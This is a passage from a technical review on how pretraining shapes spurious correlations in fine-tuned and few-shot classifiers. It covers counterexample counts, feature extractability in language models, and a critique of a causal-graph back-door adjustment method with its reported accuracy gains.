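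To test how well the theorem carries over to deep networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguished two ways test data can differ from training data. In an in-support shift, every test image could plausibly have come from the training data, and only the proportions differ. For example, in training, 90% of cats might be indoors and 90% of dogs outdoors, with the proportions reversed in testing. In an out-of-support shift, the test data contain something new, such as photographs taken at night when all the training photographs show daylight. If the theorem carries over, pretraining should help with the night photographs but not with the reversed proportions.

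They measure effective robustness. Among models trained from scratch, accuracy on the original data usually predicts accuracy on the shifted data closely. Effective robustness is the number of percentage points by which a pretrained model's accuracy on the shifted data exceeds this prediction.

They created two shifts of each kind from ImageNet:

- In the first in-support shift, every image had a coloured tint. In training, half of the images had a tint specific to their class and the rest a random one, while in testing all the tints were random.
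- In the second, half of the classes supplied only 20% of the training images but 80% of the test images.
- In the out-of-support shifts, the test images were either tinted or upside down, and the training images were neither.

After full fine-tuning on the training images, CLIP and another pretrained vision transformer had substantial effective robustness to the out-of-support shifts and almost none to the in-support ones.

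Cohen-Wang and colleagues then used a classifier to divide the images in three existing variants of ImageNet into those that could have come from ImageNet and those that could not. On sketches and artistic renditions, 55 pretrained models had much higher effective robustness for the images unlike ImageNet. But only 162 of almost 51,000 sketches resembled ImageNet photographs, so the result for sketches that resemble ImageNet rests on few images. On the third variant, ImageNet-V2, which is very similar to ImageNet, no model gained more than 1.8 points, although the largest had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion captioned images.

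Pretraining did help in some cases. A CLIP classifier built from text phrases kept some robustness to the misleading tint when it was trained only briefly or with a low learning rate, but its overall accuracy was lower. Pretraining also helped when 90% of the training images had the tint of their class. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that randomly tinted images were then so rare that the shift was close to an out-of-support one, and that the pretrained models generalised better from the few they saw. They cite a similar result by Tu and colleagues (2020) for language models. Pretraining can therefore make rare counterexamples more useful, but the training set still needs to contain some.

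These training sets were far larger than a few-shot support set. Ten photographs cover so little of the world's variety that almost every query contains something new. Pretraining therefore influences the answer much more, which is why few-shot learning works and also why it inherits so many biases. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this influence can be harmful, citing the yellow disc experiment by Salman and colleagues.

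### Support sets without counterexamples

In the worked example, a single dog on the savannah corrected the rule. How likely is a random support set to contain such a photograph? Suppose 90% of the photographs of each class show its usual background, and the rest show the usual background of the other class. If the photographs are independent random draws, the probability that five photographs of one class contain no counterexample is

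0.9⁵ = 0.59,

and the probability that ten photographs, five from each of two classes, contain none is 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35. In a 2-way 1-shot task it is 0.81.

Having at least one counterexample in each class is less likely. The probability is (1 − 0.59)² = 0.17 with five photographs per class and reaches 95% only with 35. If counterexamples make up 1% of the photographs instead of 10%, the support set needs 299 photographs in total for a 95% chance of containing even one. A developer who knows which association to worry about can instead pick one photograph of each kind.

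Even then, a model with many features may partly memorise a counterexample rather than fully unlearn the spurious correlation. Suppose the dog on the savannah wears a red collar that appears in no other photograph, and the classifier has a third weight for the collar, which starts at 0. The other examples are again the two animals in front of blank walls. To give the dog a score of −1, gradient descent now reduces the background weight from 2 to 1, instead of to 0, and gives the collar a weight of −1. A dog on the savannah without a collar then scores 0, halfway between dog and lion.

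If there are k such counterexamples, each with its own incidental feature as strong as the background, the final background weight is 2/(k + 1). Three counterexamples reduce it to 0.5, which is low enough for the shape to outweigh the background, though the background still influences the score. Such incidental features are hard to avoid when there are hundreds of features and only ten photographs.

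### A strong pretrained preference

We can also calculate how many counterexamples a model needs by treating adaptation as a choice between two rules, "go by the background" and "go by the shape". Suppose pretraining favours the background rule by odds of 100 to 1, and the model treats each rule as right 90% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, each labelled example multiplies these odds by the probability of its label under the background rule divided by its probability under the shape rule.

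Both rules give the label of a lion on the savannah a probability of 0.9, so such photographs don't change the odds between the rules, however many the support set contains. For a dog on the savannah, the background rule gives the label a probability of 0.1 and the shape rule gives it 0.9, so each counterexample of this kind divides the odds in favour of the background rule by 9. Those odds fall from 100 to about 11 after one counterexample, 1.2 after two and 0.14 after three, when the shape rule becomes the more probable one by about 7 to 1.

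If 10% of photographs are counterexamples, a support set of 30 random photographs contains three on average, but the probability that it contains at least three is only 59%. That probability is 7% for a set of ten, and raising it to 95% takes 61 photographs.

The number of counterexamples needed is the smallest whole number above

log(prior odds) / log(r / (1 − r)),

where r is how reliable the model takes each rule to be. Raising the prior odds from 100 to 10,000 increases the number only from three to five. The assumed reliability matters more. If the model takes each rule to be right only 60% of the time, it can dismiss a counterexample as noise, and it needs 12 of them to overcome odds of 100 to 1.

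This calculation describes an ideal reasoner, and gradient descent need not behave like one. Under Bayes' theorem every counterexample divides the odds by the same factor, whereas in the example with incidental features the pretrained weight shrinks only in proportion to 1/(k + 1). If it starts at 20 instead of 2, the classifier needs 20 counterexamples before it recognises a dog on the savannah, compared with two. (A later section discusses whether in-context learning is closer to the Bayesian account.)

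### Features that are easier to use

A classifier can also come to rely on the background without inheriting any weight for it. Suppose both weights start at 0, but the background signal is three times as strong as the shape signal, so that a lion on the savannah is (1, 3), with shape first. The support set has nine animals in their usual place and one counterexample. Gradient descent eventually reaches the correct weights, (1, 0), but it first fits the nine ordinary photographs, mostly through the background weight, because a stronger input produces larger updates. It then corrects the weights about 29 times more slowly, so if training ends early, the classifier still relies on the background.

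The delay is longer when the spurious feature is stronger or counterexamples are rarer. When the spurious and core features are equally strong, the correction is 9 times slower than the initial fit, and when the spurious feature is ten times as strong, it is 281 times slower. Halving the share of counterexamples roughly doubles the delay. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a related result in a more general statistical model: when a spurious feature is common in the data and stronger than the core feature, the network learns it faster early in training.

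In a pretrained network, the strength of a signal depends largely on what the network learned to represent. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) studied this in language models. It started from a puzzling result about BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. McCoy and colleagues (2019) had fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The fine-tuned model predicted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences share all their words. It used this spurious feature even though 10% of the training examples with such overlap were counterexamples, and even though the core feature, who did what to whom, can be decoded from BERT's internal representations with more than 90% accuracy.

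Lovering and colleagues tested whether evidence and ease of extraction together explain such choices. They measured the evidence against the spurious feature as the share of the fine-tuning data in which it occurs without the core feature. They measured how easy a feature is to extract, which they call its extractability, by its minimum description length (MDL). This is the number of bits needed to tell someone who already has the model's representations which examples have the feature. Few bits are needed if a classifier quickly learns to detect the feature, so the ratio MDL(spurious)/MDL(core) is high when the core feature is easy to extract compared with the spurious one.

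They first tested this on sequences of ten numbers, using a small network without pretraining. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, counterexamples had to make up only 0.1% of the training data for the network to make no errors on them. When the core feature was that the first and last numbers are equal, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network kept failing even when a large share of the examples were counterexamples.

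Lovering and colleagues next fine-tuned pretrained language models to recognise grammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of core and spurious features. In one pair, the core feature was subject-verb agreement and the spurious one was a singular noun just before the verb. They started each training set with 2,000 sentences without counterexamples, then added counterexamples at rates from 0.1% to 50% and recorded the lowest rate at which the model became almost perfect. The easier the core feature was to extract relative to the spurious one, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. For some pairs whose core feature was easier to extract, the model learned the right rule without any counterexamples. They note that they have not shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature, which would require changing extractability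 and observing the effect.

### Representing a feature and preferring it

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained versions of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on between 1 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the published version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned the models on 20 tasks in which a grammatical feature and a superficial one both predicted the label. For example, every sentence in one class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the". In some runs, they replaced up to 1% of the 10,000 training sentences with counterexamples to the superficial rule.

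| Words of pretraining text | Counterexamples needed before the grammatical rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 100 |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | Few or none |

Most of the models could learn the grammatical features when the superficial ones did not predict the label. The models with little pretraining therefore already represented most of these features but did not rely on them over the superficial ones. Additional pretraining mostly taught the models which features to rely on and reduced the number of counterexamples they needed. *Mini Minds* (2023), which tested two small language models on tasks from the same collection, also found that they did well when the training labels were unambiguous and generally worse when two rules fitted the labels.

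Results varied by feature pair. Most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but they strongly preferred capitalisation to grammar. When the choice was between capitalised words and an irregular past tense, the published RoBERTa needed 10 counterexamples, while the models pretrained on 100 million or 1 billion words needed 100. A developer therefore cannot infer from one spurious feature how many counterexamples another will require.

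It is also unclear how these figures apply to a support set of ten examples. One counterexample in ten is a rate of 10%. A rate of 0.1% was enough for RoBERTa, but its training set was large enough for that rate to provide ten counterexamples. Small support sets are well suited to correcting a spurious correlation if the rate of counterexamples matters, but poorly suited if the number matters, as it does in the Bayesian calculation. Neither Lovering and colleagues nor Warstadt and colleagues varied the size of the training set independently of the rate, so their experiments cannot show which matters.

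The trade-off also appears when training uses rewards instead of labels. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, GPT-2 was rewarded for writing positive text when the prompt contained a core feature and negative text otherwise. As the core feature became harder to extract, the share of counterexamples GPT-2 needed rose from 1% to 5% and then to 50%. In the hardest task, with many counterexamples, the model seemed to stop using the core feature and wrote negative text even when the core and spurious features were both present.

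Every counterexample in that experiment had the spurious feature but not the core feature. In most tasks, these examples did not teach GPT-2 to respond correctly to the core feature without the spurious one. In the animal example, a model might learn from dogs on the savannah that savannah does not imply a lion, but still fail to recognise a lion on a lawn.

*Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes related experiments on images in which several features predicted the label equally well. The networks preferred the feature that a linear classifier could most easily detect in the network before training. Si and colleagues point out that the notion of extractability, which was developed for fine-tuning, does not extend straightforwardly to in-context learning.

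### What more data, different data and trainable features can fix

More photographs from the same source help if the problem is a lack of counterexamples and the source contains some. Enough counterexamples will also outweigh a strong pretrained preference. But more photographs from that source won't correct the weights for features that never vary there, or separate the effects of two features that always vary together. Fixing those problems requires different photographs, such as dogs on the savannah and lions on lawns, and a few of these may help more than thousands from the original source.

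Even well-chosen photographs may fail to correct a spurious correlation if the developer freezes the features. A linear probe can only reweight the features the pretrained network provides. If the network has merged shape and background into a single number, no last layer can separate them. In the yellow-square experiment, Salman and colleagues found that balanced data removed the bias only when they trained all the layers. However, Lovering and colleagues warn that even full fine-tuning may not make a model use a core feature that is hard to extract after pretraining, because the model can rely on an easier feature instead.

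Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analysed the simplest kind of network with trainable features, in which the overall weight of each feature is the product of two trainable numbers. They reset the network's predictions to zero before fine-tuning, so it starts with no rule at all. Pretraining still influences which rule it learns. Among all the solutions that fit the new examples, fine-tuning selects the one with the lowest total penalty, where the penalty for giving a feature the weight z is

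q(z) = (√k/4) [1 − √(1 + 4z²/k) + (2z/√k) arcsinh(2z/√k)].

The number k is larger for features that the network used in pretraining, which makes the penalty on them smaller. If pretraining starts from very small weights of equal size in both layers, √k = 2|β| + γ², where β is the feature's weight after pretraining and γ is the value to which the developer resets the second layer.

In the example of the lion on the savannah and the dog on the lawn, the two weights must add up to 1, and the total penalty is lowest when each is proportional to its √k. If pretraining gave the background a weight of 1 and the shape a weight of 0, and γ² is 0.1, then √k is 2.1 for the background and 0.1 for the shape. The background therefore receives 95% of the weight, and the network classifies a dog on the savannah as a lion. Reusing features that were useful in pretraining adds little penalty, whether or not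 they are core features in the new task. Anguita and colleagues also found that this effect depends on the starting weights, and that fine-tuning involves a trade-off between reusing pretrained features and learning new ones.

Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, studied the same type of network but kept its pretrained predictions. When the initial difference in size between the two layers is very small, the penalty becomes

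R(β) = Σ |βⱼ| over new features + Σ (|βᵢ| − sᵢβᵢ) over inherited features,

where sᵢ is the sign that feature i had after pretraining. An inherited feature costs nothing as long as it keeps its sign. With the lion on the savannah and the dog on the lawn, a network that starts from (0, 2) therefore ends at (0, 1), still looking only at the background. Making the features trainable does not help when the examples cannot tell the two rules apart.

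Declèves and colleagues also calculated how much data it takes to find the right rule. Without noise in the labels, the number of examples needed is at most a constant times

s + f + m log d + log(1/δ).

Here s is the number of core features, f the number of inherited features irrelevant to the new task, m the number of core features that pretraining missed or gave the wrong sign, d the total number of features, and δ the accepted probability of failure. With 512 features, log d is about 6.2, so a missed core feature adds about six times as much to this bound as an inherited irrelevant one. Enough data removes the inherited irrelevant features completely.

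With noise, the guarantee is weaker. If training stops at the right moment, the network has found all the core features and added no new irrelevant ones, but inherited irrelevant features may remain. Declèves and colleagues write that a larger sample cannot in general rule this out, because nothing in the penalty pushes those features towards zero. Their practical effect shrinks as the number of examples, n, grows, since the bound on the total error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/√n. A method that penalizes inherited features even slightly can remove them entirely.

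These guarantees assume that the features are statistically independent. Under that assumption, the background would point to the wrong animal in about half of the photographs. The theory does not yet cover the harder case of correlated features, which arises in most few-shot tasks with a spurious background.

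## In what sense is pretraining a confounder?

The previous section traced inherited bias to starting weights and to features that are easy to use. Yue and colleagues, who gave the lion and dog example, explain this bias with a causal graph. They argue that pretrained knowledge is a common cause of a photograph's features and of the label a few-shot classifier gives it, so confounding produces part of the correlation between the two. If they are right, back-door adjustment could remove that part. Whether the argument works depends largely on what the variables in the graph stand for.

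### A stronger network that does worse on unusual queries

Yue and colleagues begin by comparing two image networks, the small ResNet-10 and the much larger WRN-28-10. They pretrained both on 64 of the 100 classes in miniImageNet, which has 600 pictures per class, then froze them and trained new classifiers on their features. The larger network was better on average. In 5-way 5-shot tasks, a linear classifier scored 79.8% with the larger network and 76.4% with the smaller one. But the larger network did worse on queries unlike the support set.

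A stronger network may be misled more easily because it recognises grass and colour more reliably, having seen them in pretraining, while lions and dogs are new to it. If most of the dogs in the support set stand on yellow grass, the stronger network is more likely to mistake a lion on yellow grass for a dog. Researchers usually report accuracy averaged over all queries, which hides the effect.

To measure how unlike the support set a query is, Yue and colleagues use the network's old classifier, which gives any photograph a score for each pretraining class. Let r be the query's scores and p_c the average scores of the support photographs in class c, with negative scores set to zero. The query's hardness is

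h = log((1 − s)/s), where s = exp(cos(r, p_y)) / Σ_c exp(cos(r, p_c)).

Here y is the query's true class, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of scores in the same proportions and 0 for lists with nothing in common. With two classes, hardness is the query's similarity to the wrong class minus its similarity to the right one. If the lion on yellow grass has a similarity of 0.8 to the support dogs and 0.5 to the support lions, its hardness is 0.3. With five classes, hardness lies between 0.39 and 2.39, and a query equally similar to all five classes has a hardness of 1.39.

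This measure doesn't take the background into account, so a query might equally be hard because it shows a lion from behind. The definition also doesn't specify which network's scores to use when comparing two networks. If each network uses its own scores, their hard queries will be different photographs, and the larger network might do worse on its hard queries only because those photographs are odder.

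The pattern reverses under meta-learning. When Yue and colleagues tested SIB, a method that learns how to update a classifier using the features of unlabelled queries, the larger network did better at every level of hardness. They had expected meta-learning to share the problem, since each of its practice tasks includes fine-tuning. They suggest that drawing many random practice tasks has an effect similar to adjusting for pretrained knowledge, but leave this to future work. The puzzle therefore concerns classifiers trained directly on frozen features.

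The evidence for the puzzle is also thin. In the published NeurIPS reviews of the paper, Reviewer 2 objected that the plot had no error bars for the dissimilar queries. Yue and colleagues promised to add them, but the reviewer replied that this did not answer the question of statistical significance. The average accuracies have 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.35 percentage points. If the dissimilar queries were a tenth of the total and independent of one another, their interval would be about three times as wide. Reviewer 3 asked for a test with an additional, weaker network, but the published experiments still use only two networks.

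A bias towards easily extracted features could also produce the same pattern without a confounder. Hermann and colleagues found that this bias was stronger in deeper networks.

### The graph and its arrows

The graph has four variables. D is the pretrained knowledge, which Yue and colleagues define as the pretraining dataset and the network trained on it. X is the list of features the network computes for a photograph. C is the same photograph described in concepts learned in pretraining. For example, C can represent a school bus, which was not a pretraining class, by its resemblance to the pretraining classes "ashcan", "unicycle" and "sign". Y is the classifier's output, such as its scores for the new classes. Yue and colleagues justify the graph's five arrows as follows.

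- D → X: the pretrained network computes the features.
- D → C: trained networks tend to arrange photographs along a limited number of meaningful dimensions, and pretraining determines what those dimensions are.
- X → C: a photograph's features determine its position along these dimensions.
- C → Y: any classifier uses the concepts, even if it receives only the features.
- X → Y: the features may contain information that the concepts miss. Yue and colleagues drop this arrow when C represents X completely.

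The arrow C → Y needs the most defence. Suppose the features are a combination of two concepts and a remainder, x = c₁b₁ + c₂b₂ + e, where b₁ is the direction in feature space that stands for grass and c₁ is the amount of grass in the photograph. A linear classifier with weights w then computes

w·x = c₁(w·b₁) + c₂(w·b₂) + w·e.

It gives grass the weight w·b₁ even though it is never given c₁. Yue and colleagues add that without this arrow, D could affect Y only through X. Once X is known, the labels would then not depend on pretrained knowledge, which they think would make it impossible to learn useful representations without labels.

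The only arrow into X comes from D, so the only back-door path from X to Y is X ← D → C → Y. In the example, the network learned to detect grass during pretraining, so its features for the lion photograph include grass (D → X). The same knowledge makes grass one of the concepts that describe the photograph, and the classifier uses it as context for the label "lion" (D → C → Y). Grass therefore becomes correlated with the label, although it does not determine whether an animal is a lion.

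Yue and colleagues therefore want a classifier to estimate P(Y | do(X)) instead of P(Y | X), and they propose averaging over D to do this. Holding C fixed would also block the path, but it would remove the part of X's effect that passes through C, just as adjusting for blood pressure would remove part of the drug's effect.

### Why many examples are supposed to help

The graph is the same however many labelled examples there are, yet classifiers trained on many examples do far better. In 5-way tasks on miniImageNet, Yue and colleagues report 95% accuracy with 550 photographs per class and 79% with five. They argue that the usual explanation, that more data makes an estimate more precise, is not enough, because if a correlation is confounded, more data only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

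Their own explanation is that a photograph's identity, I, acts as an instrumental variable when there are many photographs. Choosing a photograph determines its features, so the graph gains an arrow I → X. The identity is unrelated to the pretrained knowledge, D, because X is a collider on the path between them, I → X ← D. If all the effects were linear, dividing the slope of Y on I by the slope of X on I would give the effect of X on Y, as in the coin-toss example. Image classification is not linear, and they cite Balke and Pearl (1997) for the result that an instrument then only puts bounds on the effect. They conclude that a classifier trained to predict the label of each photograph, P(Y | I), will approximate P(Y | do(X)).

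With few photographs, they argue, a model can work out which picture a list of features came from. In a 1-shot task, each class has only one picture, so the match is one to one. They represent this by adding an arrow X → I. An instrument must be unrelated to Y once all arrows into X are deleted, but the path I ← X → C → Y survives the deletion, so I is no longer an instrument. (They also list the path I ← X ← D → C → Y, but the deletion removes that one.)

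Reviewer 2 asked why the number of samples should change a causal graph. The reply repeated that the match is one to one in the 1-shot case, and that tracing a picture among many is practically impossible. This describes what a model can infer, not what causes what. A footprint can identify the person who left it without affecting who that person is, but an arrow X → I would mean that changing a photograph's features changes which photograph it is.

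The added arrow also forms a loop with I → X, and causal graphs of this kind do not allow loops. The reply calls the pair a "bi-directed edge", a term that usually stands for a hidden common cause. On that reading, deleting the arrows into X also removes the edge, and I is still a valid instrument in the few-shot case. It is also unclear that having many examples hides a picture's identity, because a 5-way 550-shot task has 2,750 photographs, and two different photographs will hardly ever have the same 512 features.

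The gap between 79% and 95% doesn't settle the matter, because the queries come from the same collection as the support photographs, and a classifier that relied partly on backgrounds would also improve with more data. Adapting on many examples also doesn't always remove the influence of pretraining. Salman and colleagues found that a standard ImageNet model, in which they had planted no bias, still responded to a pasted yellow disc after adaptation on the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10.

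Reviewer 2 also pointed out that if every lion in the support set stands on grass, grass remains predictive however many lions there are. Yue and colleagues replied that the adjustment keeps the grass feature but weights its contribution by P("grass"). The reviewer was not convinced, because the confounding in the example has nothing to do with the number of images. This seems right, since more photographs help only if they include counterexamples, and a biased sample of 550 lions may include none. The meta-review called the paper solid but agreed that the reviewer had a valid concern about which confounding effects the method can resolve.

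### What the variables stand for

The main complaint of Reviewer 2 was that the variables are not well defined. Is D a dataset drawn from a collection of datasets, a set of trained weights, or both? How does C differ from X? In one of the proposed algorithms C is a set of feature positions, and in another it is a list of numbers. The other reviewers were more favourable, and Reviewer 4 praised the paper's theoretical basis. In their reply, the authors wrote the graph as three equations:

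X := f_X(I, D), C := f_C(X, D), Y := f_Y(X, C).

Here f_X is the pretrained network, f_C expresses the features in terms of a piece of pretrained knowledge, and f_Y is the classifier trained on the support set. I is a support photograph in training and a query in testing. D becomes a set of pieces of knowledge, each either a group of features or a pretraining class.

These equations are clearer, but they have no separate variables for the animal and the grass. Both are part of X, so an intervention on X sets both. For example, the classifier with weights (1, 2) in the previous section calls a dog on the savannah a lion, and it still does if someone sets the features to the same values by hand. The wrong answer is a causal effect of those features, so replacing P(Y | X) with P(Y | do(X)) does not correct it. Detecting the error requires an intervention on the background alone. Salman and colleagues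 made this kind of intervention in their planted-bias experiment when they added a yellow square to a photograph and left the rest unchanged.

Reviewer 1 attributed the problem to the classifier, which fails to discard the spurious correlation, rather than to the pretrained feature extractor, and the authors agreed. When the feature extractor detects grass in a picture of a lion on grass, its output is correct, but the new classifier gives the grass too much weight.

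### From image to label or from label to image?

Researchers also disagree about the direction of the arrow between X and Y. Reviewer 2 noted that most earlier work draws it from the label to the image. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, describe most machine learning tasks as inferring causes from effects. For example, a writer's intention to write a seven produces the image of the digit. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) ends with a dialogue in which one speaker argues the opposite, that people label photographs by looking at them, so the pixels cause the labels. The other speaker mentions an exception, an X-ray labelled with the result of a biopsy. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the direction depends on how people collected the data. If they annotated existing images, the image causes the label, and if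 the label came first, it causes the image.

Some indirect evidence favours the arrow from label to image. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) presents both views and reports that adding unlabelled images usually improves image classifiers. If images caused labels, more unlabelled images should not help to predict the labels, because the distribution of a cause contains no information about how the cause produces its effect. Kilbertus and colleagues also use this principle. The results of Yue and colleagues include a similar gain in 1-shot tasks with ResNet-10, where SIB scored 57.2% when given one query at a time and 67.1% when given a set of unlabelled queries together.

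Yue and colleagues argue that the arrow runs from image to label because the labels are complex. They accept that a label might generate the image if the labels are as distinct as the ten digits. But "lion" and "dog" share properties such as soft fur, so the researchers regard classification as reasoning, like concluding from "fur" and "four-legged" that an animal is a meerkat.

This describes how people name animals, so it supports the arrow only if Y is a name that someone gives after looking. If Y is the animal's species, there is no causal effect of X on Y to estimate, because changing the picture doesn't change the species. The annotator's label is not an effect of X either, because annotators look at the photograph and not at the 512 numbers a network computes from it. Yue and colleagues define Y as the classifier's output, which is an effect of X. But their argument about instrumental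 variables requires Y to be the annotators' labels, because the classifier learns from them. The graph therefore uses Y for two variables with different causes.

### A constant cannot confound

A more basic objection is that a confounder has to vary. If all 700 patients in the drug study had been women, sex could not have explained any difference between those who took the drug and those who did not. Neither Yue and colleagues nor the reviewers raise this objection, although Reviewer 2 comes close by asking what a sample of D would be.

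Boccia, La Torre and colleagues (2007) point out in *A critical appraisal of epidemiological studies comes from basic knowledge* that age confounds a comparison only if the groups differ in age. They describe restriction as the simplest way to prevent confounding. For example, researchers who suspect that alcohol confounds the link between smoking and cancer of the larynx can enrol only non-drinkers.

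A developer who adapts one pretrained network has, in effect, restricted the study to a single value of D, since every support photograph and every query passes through the same network. If that value is d₀, the back-door formula has only one term:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = P(Y | X = x, D = d₀) × 1 = P(Y | X = x).

Adjusting for D then changes nothing.

A constant hardly qualifies as a confounder even under a looser definition. *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) compares six candidate definitions from the statistical literature, and a constant fails five of them. It is not associated with the exposure, it is never a necessary member of a set of adjustment variables (which rules out two definitions), and adjusting for it neither reduces bias nor changes the estimate. It can meet only the one that requires a variable to block a back-door path in the causal diagram,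 and then only because someone has drawn the arrows. The five it fails include the definition the paper recommends, which requires a confounder to belong to some set of variables that removes the confounding only when all of them are included.

D could be read as a variable that ranges over many pretrained networks. If one pooled the features and outputs of these networks, D would be a common cause of both. But someone who uses a single network does not face this confounding. The pooled features would also not be comparable, since ResNet-10 produces 512 numbers and WRN-28-10 produces 640, and the tenth number in one has no particular relation to the tenth in the other.

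In their reply to the reviewers, the authors let D range over pieces of knowledge within one network, such as eight groups of 64 features. Adjustment requires D to differ from one photograph to the next, as sex differed between patients in the drug study, but every photograph has features in all eight groups. The algorithm's designers simply chose the weight of 1/8 that each group receives. If the pieces are pretraining classes, a photograph's resemblance to each class does vary. But the network computes this resemblance from the photograph's features, which makes it an effect of X, and back-door adjustment must not include effects of X.

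D could also stand for the circumstances in which people take photographs. A place influences both which animals live there and what the background looks like, so it is a real confounder of species and background. It can affect both the pretraining pictures and the new ones. *CausalFSFG* (2025), whose graph a later section discusses, comes closer to this reading by including the biased selection of labelled examples in its confounder. On this reading, however, pretraining is one of the ways a correlation in the world reaches the classifier, rather than the confounder itself.

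The original claim is correct only in that pretraining influences both the features and the prediction, since a different network would have produced different features and perhaps a different answer. For one fixed network, this influence works like the starting weights in the previous section, which decided the answer where the labelled examples did not. Averaging over a common cause does not remove this influence, because pretraining does not vary when the network is fixed. An algorithm derived from the graph may still improve accuracy, but not by removing confounding.

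## Does adjusting for pretrained knowledge improve few-shot classifiers?

Yue and colleagues derived three algorithms from their causal graph that developers can add to most few-shot classifiers. Accuracy rose in every setting they tested. However, methods not based on a causal graph improve accuracy about as much, so the gains are weak evidence that the algorithms remove a confounder.

All three algorithms are versions of the same back-door formula:

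P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_d P(Y | X = x, D = d, C = g(x, d)) P(D = d).

Adjusting for pretrained knowledge requires choosing the pieces of knowledge d, the function g that describes a photograph in terms of one piece, and the weight P(D = d) that each piece gets.

### Averaging over groups of features

In feature-wise adjustment, each piece of knowledge is a group of features. With ResNet-10, the algorithm has four steps:

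1. Cut the 512 features into n equal groups by position. With n = 8, the first group is features 1 to 64, the second is features 65 to 128, and so on.
2. In each group, drop the features that are almost zero in this photograph (an absolute value of 0.001 or less).
3. Predict the class from the remaining features of each group separately.
4. Average the eight predictions.

If [x]ᵢ stands for the features kept from group i, the result is

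P(Y | do(X = x)) = (1/n) Σᵢ P(Y | [x]ᵢ).

Feature-wise adjustment can help when a misleading feature is strong and confined to one group. Suppose an image shows a lion on yellow grass. The feature group that responds to the grass has a score of 6, and the other seven, which respond to the animal's shape, score −0.5 each, where a positive score means "dog". An ordinary linear classifier adds the scores, gets 2.5 and predicts "dog". Feature-wise adjustment first converts each score into a probability of "dog", which is 0.998 for the grass group and 0.378 for each of the others. It then averages these to get 0.455 and predicts "lion". The grass group can add at most 1/8 to the average, however strong its signal is.

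If the same evidence were spread evenly over the groups, each would have a score of 0.31, and the average probability of "dog" would be 0.58. The correction therefore depends on whether the groups match real concepts. Yue and colleagues argue that each feature has its own meaning, but 64 neighbouring features do not necessarily form a concept. Shuffling the 512 features and rearranging the next layer to match would change which features are neighbours without changing any of the network's predictions. A NeurIPS reviewer asked how Yue and colleagues could guarantee that causal factors would not be spread across several groups. The cap also applies to any evidence concentrated in one group, so it would weaken a strong shape signal as much as a strong grass signal.

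The equal weights are another assumption. Unlike the shares of men and women in the drug example, they do not correspond to any population. A second reviewer asked whether they should depend on the distribution of the data.

### Adding averages of the pretraining classes

In class-wise adjustment, each piece of knowledge is one of the m classes from pretraining, such as the 64 in miniImageNet. The network's old classifier gives the probability P(aᵢ | x) that a photograph belongs to class aᵢ. The algorithm multiplies this probability by x̄ᵢ, the average features of the pretraining photographs in that class, and joins the result to the photograph's own features (written ⊕):

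P(Y | do(X = x)) = (1/m) Σᵢ P(Y | x ⊕ P(aᵢ | x) x̄ᵢ).

Computing this would mean running the classifier once for each pretraining class, so Yue and colleagues use an approximation that moves the sum inside:

P(Y | do(X = x)) ≈ P(Y | x ⊕ (1/m) Σᵢ P(aᵢ | x) x̄ᵢ).

The approximation replaces the average of many probabilities with one probability calculated from the average score. For a linear classifier, the average score equals the score of the average input, so averaging the inputs instead of the scores adds no further error.

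After this step, the algorithm trains a single classifier instead of averaging over predictions. The classifier's input is 1,024 numbers instead of 512, and the second half is a smoothed version of the photograph, made from the average features of the pretraining classes it resembles. If the network classifies a school bus as 50% "sign", 30% "ashcan" and 20% "unicycle", the second half combines those classes' average features in the same proportions, divided by m. This is an odd way to reduce the influence of pretraining, because if a pretraining class usually appeared on grass, its average features include grass, and the algorithm passes them on to the new classifier.

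The combined adjustment applies both methods. It joins the smoothed features to the original ones, cuts both halves into groups, predicts from each pair of matching groups, and averages:

P(Y | do(X = x)) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ P(Y | [x]ᵢ ⊕ (1/m) Σⱼ [P(aⱼ | x) x̄ⱼ]ᵢ).

With eight groups, each prediction uses up to 128 numbers. Yue and colleagues also assume that features and classes combine linearly. Without that assumption, the adjustment would have to cover every possible combination of pieces, and 64 classes have 2⁶⁴ combinations.

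### How much accuracy improved

The table shows the percentage accuracy that Yue and colleagues report for two classifiers on five-way miniImageNet tasks with ResNet-10. The nearest-centroid classifier averages the features of each class's support photographs and assigns a query to the class with the nearest average. The 95% confidence intervals are between ±0.34 and ±0.47 percentage points.

| Adjustment | Linear, 1-shot | Linear, 5-shot | Nearest centroid, 1-shot | Nearest centroid, 5-shot |
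|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.26 | 76.38 | 55.92 | 76.63 |
| Feature-wise | 57.37 | 76.84 | 60.71 | 77.98 |
| Class-wise | 59.45 | 77.23 | 61.32 | 78.36 |
| Combined | 60.13 | 77.97 | 62.31 | 78.42 |

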